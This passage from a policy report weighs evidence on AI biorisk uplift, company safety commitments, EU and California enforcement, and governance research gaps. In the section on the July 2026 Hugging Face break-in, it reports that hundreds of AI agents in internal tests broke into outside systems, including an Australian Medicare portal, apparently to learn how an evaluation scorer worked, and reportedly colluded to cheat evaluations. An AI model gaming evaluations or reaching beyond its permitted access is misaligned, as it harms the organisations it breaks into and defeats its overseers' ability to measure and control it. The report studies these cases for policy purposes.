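The medians differ by 0.85 points, but the typical expert here expects a fall of only 0.1, which would avert at least 100 deaths a year. The average fall is about 2 points, which would avert at least 2,000 deaths a year. An analyst would need each expert's pair of answers to know which of these figures is closest to the panel's view.

The estimate also applies only to the whole package of measures. A government couldn't expect the risk to fall to 0.4% if it required DNA screening but companies kept publishing the weights of their most capable models.

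### From a capability to expected deaths

Unlike the survey, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets out the steps by which an AI ability would lead to an epidemic. It covers one route, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

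Righetti puts the current yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%. He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps attackers with planning. Under these assumptions, the chance rises to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

In this scenario, AI multiplies the number of people who could carry out the work by 11, but the chance of an epidemic by only about seven. Most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to attempt an attack than people with one. No test of an AI system can measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, so this part of the estimate rests on case studies and judgement.

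Righetti's estimate of the chance with AI is very uncertain. His 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his best estimate without AI.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, which he identifies as the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, in which the same AI ability raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. At Righetti's value per death, those 6,000 extra deaths would come to about $50 billion a year, half the OpenAI threshold.

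### The trial with novices

A laboratory trial can provide evidence on one part of this chain, the share of people who could do the practical work with help from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, in which Righetti also took part. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for the eight-week study in summer 2025.

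A random draw gave 77 participants access to the internet and to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Because chance decided who got AI, a large difference between the groups would most likely be due to AI. Both groups worked without guidance on tasks that represent stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public versions would allow.

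Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) who had only the internet. Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

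They therefore ran an analysis that pooled the results from all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their chance of success. This analysis was also post-hoc (not planned in advance), so it deserves less weight because researchers can choose among many possible analyses. The AI group did get further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. This is consistent with a modest benefit, and a longer trial might have turned some of this progress into completed tasks.

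### What forecasters expected, and how much they changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the actual results.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
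|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants in the institute's earlier survey had expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but these forecasters overestimated how much AI would help a person in a laboratory.

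The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

A small revision is reasonable because the definition includes accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with whether AI can teach a novice, and because the trial tested only one kind of attacker and one summer's models. The starting figure was 0.3%, even though o3 had matched the top virologists months before this survey. If forecasters had believed that this result alone made an epidemic five times as likely, their median should have been closer to 1.5%. The comparison is loose, since the two surveys had different panels and slightly different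 definitions, but it is another reason not to treat the 1.5% as a current estimate.

### Why the tests and the trial disagree

A third study falls between the virology test and the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87). They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

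| Evidence | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test | AI alone | 55–61% for the latest models in May 2026; 22% for experts |
| Problems on a computer | Novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Laboratory trial | Novices | 5.2% finished with AI; 6.6% without |

The virology test shows whether AI can answer a question an expert has already put into words. A novice may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often did better than novices using AI. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half what the latest models score alone, although some of that gap exists because models have since improved. In the laboratory, a novice also has to carry out the advice by hand over weeks and work out why something failed.

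The trial showed several signs of these losses. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can't convey. People in the AI group also thought the models were less useful in the eighth week than they had in the second, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

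*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that AI at the time added little to what an attacker could find on the internet, and that access to information is only one of the steps that lead to harm. The computer study has since shown that the first conclusion is out of date, at least for solving problems on a screen, and the laboratory trial supports the second.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found evidence against the idea that practical skill is a lasting barrier which better AI can't remove. The evidence came from a review of the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks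 showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones, and that a few had used the wrong method. Only 29 had both right, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41% (12 out of 29).

Bad advice from AI therefore explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind that advice. The 41% is an upper bound, since people who chose well may also have had better manual skills. A novice with a 2026 model might still not finish the whole sequence, because correct advice removes only one of the obstacles.

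As of early November 2026, no group appears to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models. Developers have instead been making their tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks in which AI must interpret raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in older tests may hide the ambiguity that scientists face. Such a test could narrow the gap between test questions and laboratory work, but it still doesn't involve novices.

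### Developers' thresholds and what a regulator could infer

In 2025, without waiting for the trial, the leading companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Their thresholds generally depend on whether a model gives such people meaningful help, which leaves room for judgement about how much help is meaningful. The evidence behind these decisions was limited. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and that Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3.

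Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial. The result might mean that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary for novices in the summer of 2025, but the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of success. Whether the precaution was a false alarm therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, a question that arises for any if-then rule when results are inconclusive.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because although they have the most to learn, people with training have fewer obstacles left to overcome. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's safety tests, includes a written exercise for biologists with doctorates. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though the reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. A threshold that mentions only novices could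 miss this kind of help, and no laboratory trial seems to measure it.

Regulators can draw different conclusions from biology tests and from trials with people. When AI did worse than experts on the tests, a low score was good reason to think a model added little danger. Now that AI beats the experts, a high score doesn't show how much danger a model adds, so regulators need trials with people. A trial that finds no large effect justifies a lower risk estimate for the models it tested, but it doesn't establish that a model released a year later is safe.

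Timing makes this difficult. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. He proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the results of the quicker tests used at each release correctly. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and he considers people who can run such studies scarcer than the money to fund them.

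Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI has the ability described in the safeguards scenario, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a trial would bring the safeguards in a year earlier. Multiplying both probabilities by the $8.5 billion benefit gives about $2.1 million, slightly more than the cost of the trial. This figure does not subtract the cost of the safeguards.

Regular trials help only if a developer can still act on the results. A company can tighten safeguards after a worrying trial if it has kept the model's weights private, but it can't take back weights it has published. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before a company publishes a model's weights than before it releases a model that stays on its servers.

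The forecasts could also help set an if-then rule. Parry and colleagues asked how a repeat of the trial would change the estimated risk of an outbreak. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A government could attach a response to each result before running the trial, when nobody knows which companies the result will hurt. The forecasters don't expect such results soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, though forecasters had also expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists.

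A rule of this kind would need a larger trial than the one in 2025. Righetti's scenario of concern begins when AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. At the upper end of Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks, AI multiplies the success rate by 2.35. That would raise the internet group's rate from 6.6% to about 15.5%, an increase of nearly nine percentage points. The largest trial so far could therefore barely rule out a 10-point increase, even on tasks simpler than making a virus.

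Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early are worth considering whatever the next trial finds, because both would also protect against attackers who don't use AI, and early detection would help with natural epidemics too. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in British government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats.

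## Companies, incidents and laws observed in operation

After companies make commitments and legislatures pass laws, analysts can study what people do next, which forecasts and laboratory trials cannot show. By early December 2026, the evidence included several versions of company safety policies, break-ins by AI agents at outside organisations, and the first months of enforcement in the European Union and California.

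### Scoring companies against their promises

A compliance study divides a commitment into small claims and checks each one. In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, many of them in general terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) divided the text into 30 indicators, each worded as in the original. For example, one commitment includes "advancing AI safety research", so one indicator was whether the company does that. A company earned the point if the researchers found public documentation from the company showing that it did.

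The 16 companies earned just over half of the points on average, and OpenAI did best with 83%. They did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company can score zero either because its security is poor or because it keeps its security arrangements private, which is partly sensible because a detailed description might help a thief. Scores can also be too high, since a company gets the point for a documented practice even if its staff ignore it.

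*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which twelve developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have earned only about half of the available points.

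The gap between 83% and 35% arises mostly because the two studies measure different things. The White House study measures whether companies kept their promises, so a company can do well by promising little. The framework study measures how good the promises are, and its results depend on the comparison with older industries. Nuclear regulators can set numerical risk limits because they have decades of data on failures. Marking AI developers down for lacking such limits partly penalises them for lacking knowledge that nobody has yet. That excuse doesn't apply to criteria about management, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

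Legislators can use the framework scores without accepting the criteria behind them. If one developer already follows a practice, its competitors will find it hard to argue that a law requiring it is unworkable.

### What a voluntary commitment can secure

Neither study can show whether a commitment holds up when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is one example. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If the company's models became too capable for its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

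On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its earlier pledge to pause AI development. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which the company said would make it more transparent and accountable.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons for the change. The argument has some force, because if several companies are about equally close to building a dangerous model, a pause by one does little to delay the danger and may leave a less careful company in the lead.

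An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was still responsible for the impression that it could not change the policy. One reader replied that Anthropic staff had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that they should hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken, and that some now disregard any AI company's safety promises.

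Both accounts can be true, because the written policy allowed revision and staff described it as firmer than it was. An analyst should go by the text and ask who can change it and what they would lose by changing it. A government that had delayed a law because companies had promised to pause would have been relying on a pledge that one company could withdraw in a day. Competition also made the pledge most likely to fail when the public would need it most.

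While it lasted, the policy led Anthropic to add its precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Because the text was public, critics could also see immediately what had changed. A company that never promised to pause attracts no such criticism, so judging companies only by broken promises would reward those that make none.

Laws can make such promises firmer. Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. To create a pause that companies can't cancel, a legislature would have to write the condition into law for all of them, which would also address Anthropic's complaint about competitors.

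### The Hugging Face break-in

Policy analysts study incidents to learn what happened, which conditions allowed it, and what rule might have prevented it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were involved. OpenAI then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own.

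OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traced the break-in to internal security tests in which the models ran with reduced safeguards. A research model that the company had never released was mainly responsible. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged in May, and the company judged it as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security. The technical report also showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

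The outside investigators focused on what the agents did and why. Three people wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after spending a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), although people had earlier believed there were one or two. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

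The two reports differ more in scope than in findings. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* says the period was 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the outside review left out May and most of June, when the behaviour first appeared. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did in July, but must rely on the company's account of what its staff knew beforehand. Someone deciding what duties to impose on developers needs to know more about the earlier period.

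The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services. METR also reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. These are good signs, but the investigators still needed an invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, decides for itself what to examine after a plane crash and can compel witnesses to testify.

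A disclosure rule is the easiest policy to test against this case. Foo (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public. The known number of agents later grew from one or two to about 700, which strengthens the argument for following a short first notice with a fuller report.

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the incident became public late. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such cases, mentions it in passing. A report filed in Sacramento or Brussels wouldn't help Australian officials unless somebody passed it on. A good rule would make developers notify the owner of the affected system directly, in any country.

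Containment is harder to regulate because many duties in AI law begin when a company releases a model, and this model was still internal. A containment duty would cover testing, and might require a developer to isolate its test systems, watch for escapes, and stop the test and tell a regulator after the first escape. OpenAI had warning signs weeks in advance, so such a rule might have prevented the attack. But testers weaken a model's safeguards on purpose to measure the most it can do, so a rule that stopped tests too readily would leave officials knowing less about dangerous capabilities.

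The computer crime law used against Robert Tappan Morris punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended a break-in. A victim could instead sue for negligence, arguing that a careful company would have acted on the warning signs. OpenAI's published account of those signs might then help the victim's case, which would discourage other companies from being as frank. Aviation law addresses this problem by barring the Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, but it lets victims prove the facts in other ways. Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face, so courts may eventually clarify some of this.

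One break-in can't show how common such events are, but nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also hacked into three organisations during tests. Victims with weaker security teams than Hugging Face's may not have noticed a break-in.

### The first months of enforcement in Europe

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules began to apply. It added 38 people to its AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Hugging Face attack happened before the Commission could impose the new penalties, so that summer's incidents aren't a fair test of whether they deter companies.

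The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

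In October the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the companies that had received binding requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). By late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

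The requests have therefore let officials press for details that the companies hadn't volunteered. Outsiders can't tell how much the officials learned, because the replies aren't public. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

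Any such case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and for testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. Bloomberg's sources describe a possible way around it by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The testing exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and nobody planned for agents to attack Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, the Act could exempt a model as research even if it does serious damage outside the company.

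### California's first year

SB 53 took effect seven months before the Commission's powers did, but there is less evidence so far of how it works in practice. California's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any enforcement action by early December 2026. The state's emergency office, which receives the incident reports, doesn't have to start publishing yearly summaries until January 2027. When the law was a month old, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, thought it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

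| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement possible since | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Main enforcer | European Commission's AI Office | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| How officials may learn of a breach | Information requests, their own model evaluations, whistleblowers | Company filings, whistleblowers, press reports |
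| Known action by early December 2026 | Information requests; formal cases reportedly planned | None announced |

For a company with sales of $40 billion a year, 3% of annual sales is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's largest fine for a single violation. Bad publicity may therefore deter such a company more than California's fine.

In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. By that standard, the law succeeds only if officials learn things from it that they wouldn't otherwise have learned, and it didn't require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. Large developers must also send the state a summary, typically every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Those summaries might have contained something useful about agents in testing, but outsiders can't check.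 The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Three of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's emergency office, which is relevant when weighing its advice on how to implement the law.

California and the EU have the same weakness as the compliance studies, because their officials also start with what companies choose to write. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. European campaigners make a similar complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those claims. Audit laws are one proposed remedy.

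### Separating a law's effect from everything else

An analyst would struggle to tell which law caused a company's behavior, even knowing exactly what the company did. Many large developers now publish safety frameworks, as SB 53 requires, but the twelve companies that Bengio and colleagues counted had done so in 2025, before the law took effect. Some may have been preparing for the law, while others were following commitments they had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

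Economists often handle this problem with a difference-in-differences comparison, which uses the change in an unaffected group to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose SB 53 covers ten developers in full, and ten smaller ones fall outside its main duties. Over a year, the number with a published framework rises from six to nine in the first group and from three to five in the second. The estimated effect of the law is

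(9 − 6) − (5 − 3) = 1 company.

Crediting the law with all three new frameworks would overstate its effect, unless the small developers were copying the large ones. The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the law, which is doubtful here because the largest developers face more pressure from customers, journalists and European officials.

Comparing states wouldn't help much either, because a developer can write one framework that satisfies every state, so a law in one state changes what the company does in the others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and the laws that AEI compares in California, New York and Illinois all combine frameworks with incident reporting. In Europe, comparing companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models with those that refused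 to sign, such as Meta, wouldn't work well. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that signing is voluntary, and the companies that sign may be the ones that already complied.

Incident counts can also mislead. If incidents doubled from 20 to 40 while the share that companies report rose from 25% to 50%, reports would rise from 5 to 20. An official who saw only the reports might conclude that AI had become four times as dangerous, or that the reporting law had become four times as effective.

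A second source would help to separate the two. Suppose developers report 12 incidents, victims and whistleblowers independently reveal 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Developers reported 60% of the incidents that others found, so if they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. Ecologists use this method to count animals from two rounds of trapping. It requires the lists to be independent, and with AI they often aren't, because a victim's announcement can prompt a developer to search its own records. The lists then share more incidents than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low.

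The clearest evidence of enforcement's effect may come from duties that companies had been ignoring. A year after the EU began requiring developers to publish detailed summaries of their training data, more than 30 still hadn't done so. If most of them publish soon after the August requests, enforcement is the likely cause, because the duty itself hadn't changed.

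## Governance questions that receive little attention

Compliance studies and incident reviews start with problems people have already noticed. To find problems that few people are working on, analysts count the laws or research papers on each one, or ask specialists what they think is missing. Either method can show where attention is scarce, but an analyst still has to judge whether more attention would help.

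### What federal documents cover

In September 2026 Hung and colleagues published a count of US federal AI policy, covering 684 proposed and enacted documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents came from an archive kept by CSET, a Washington think tank. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 types of risk and 14 sectors of the economy, from 1 (no mention) to 3 ("good coverage"). A document scores 3 for a risk only if it describes specific measures against that risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

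Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those mentions that reach a 3. The table gives both for the four most covered risks, the four least covered, and toxic content, which has the greatest depth.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
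| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Unreliable AI | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human work | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

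No risk gets good coverage in more than half of the documents that mention it. Some of this brevity may be deliberate, since a short rule can leave room for unforeseen circumstances. It may also mean that officials acknowledge a danger without giving anyone a duty to deal with it. The share of documents with good coverage is unstable for rarely mentioned risks. For AI agents, one additional document with detailed coverage would raise it from 11% to 20%.

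Hung and colleagues then compared each sector's coverage with its vulnerability ratings from the Delphi study of 272 experts. The median expert rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents (14%) mention the sector. Health care and social assistance appears in 170 documents (25%), and national security in 415 (61%).

To measure the mismatch for one sector and one risk, the team calculated

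attention divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1) / 4 − share of the documents on that risk that also mention the sector.

The first term converts a rating between 1 and 5 into a number between 0 and 1. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75. If 20% of the documents on the risk mention the sector, the divergence is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. For fraud in the finance sector, the median rating was 5 and the share was 20%, so the divergence was 0.80.

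Each sector's overall score is the root mean square of its 24 divergences (the square root of the average of their squares), which gives extra weight to large divergences. For example, two divergences of 0.4 would give a score of 0.4, while divergences of 0.1 and 0.7 would give 0.5, although both pairs average 0.4. Squaring also removes minus signs, so getting more attention than its rating suggests can raise a sector's score too. Finance had the highest score.

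A second version takes account of depth by replacing the share of documents with

√(share × (0.1 + 0.9 × depth)).

In the example with a rating of 4 and a 20% share, the divergence is 0.61 if none of the documents gives good coverage and 0.42 if half of them do. Finance and health care had the largest gaps on this version.

Hung and colleagues warn that these scores can only rank sectors. A vulnerability of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of documents should mention the sector. Nearly every sector appears to get too little attention because most ratings are high and most documents are narrow. The count also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. The project compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before using Claude for the rest, and the results don't account for Claude's errors.

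The most important caveat is that the archive generally excludes laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a ban on deceptive lending applies to a bank whether a clerk or an AI system wrote the letter to the borrower. Because finance and health care are already heavily regulated, the gap is a reason to check existing banking and medical law for holes, but it doesn't prove that either sector needs an AI statute. The archive also leaves out state laws.

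### What researchers publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with an emphasis on models that produce text. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. To find research on safety and reliability, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "bias", then had an OpenAI model check the results. This left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts.

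The study's main figures on deployment come from a separate keyword search, which found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the team counted 67 of 1,527 papers for companies and 217 of 3,578 for universities. Elsewhere the study gives smaller adjusted totals of 1,272 and 3,140, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%.

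Keyword searches can overcount or undercount. A paper that tests whether a model can summarise financial reports counts as finance research even if it has nothing to do with risk. Only 18% of the finance papers were also safety papers. A medical study that used none of the search terms wouldn't count. The team also excluded system cards, where companies report many of their safety tests. The percentages are a rough measure of what companies publish and may understate what they study.

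After the adjustment for authorship, 22 papers covered behavioural subjects such as flattery and persuasion, but none dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with an AI. This gap is more striking than the difference between 4% and 6%. By then, plaintiffs had sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

### Asking specialists what is missing

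A research agenda can include questions that no paper has addressed, which a count of papers would miss. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractable if $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score out of 25. Monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7.

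Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited to the survey took part, and each rated just a few areas. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, but for the top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, three rated importance and four rated tractability. The survey also left out governance research.

Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, list governance questions instead. They want statistical estimates of how much regulation reduces accidents, because they know of many case studies of particular industries but no estimate of the average effect of a measure such as creating a new agency. Such an estimate would help fill the largest gap in the cost-benefit test, which is how much a rule would reduce risk. Counting documents by risk would not have revealed that the estimate was missing, because the question applies to every risk.

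Research agendas also reflect the views and experience of the people who write them. Barnard and Robertson chose the questions that seemed most important to Barnard, and neither had held a post in AI governance. *Advanced AI Governance* marks likely gaps by listing topics with no sources under them, although a blank entry may only mean the search missed the relevant work.

A long list of problems can be a sign of progress. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many problems become visible only after substantial work on an area, so a short list may mean that nobody yet understands the area well enough to describe its problems. They also left out monitoring and review to keep their project manageable, so a count of their problems by topic would show a gap there that they created on purpose.

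A topic with few documents may not be valuable to work on, because existing law may already deal with it, the danger may be small, or nobody may know how to reduce it. O'Brien's respondents considered eight areas highly important but didn't expect $10 million over two years to achieve much in them. AI welfare appears in no federal document, but the Delphi panel rated most sectors no more than moderately vulnerable to it. That rating doesn't settle whether the topic deserves work, because the possible victims are the AI systems themselves. Under Bardach's test for gathering evidence, research is worth little if it has almost no chance of changing a decision, even if few people have done it.

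The five questions below all bear on decisions that governments or companies already face.

### Effects after release

Developers can test a model before release only on uses they have thought of. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) explains that doctors and patients change their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, so a test that resembled real use at launch may not resemble it a year later. Finding out whether patients' health improved is even harder, because separate organisations hold the records and may be unable to share them.

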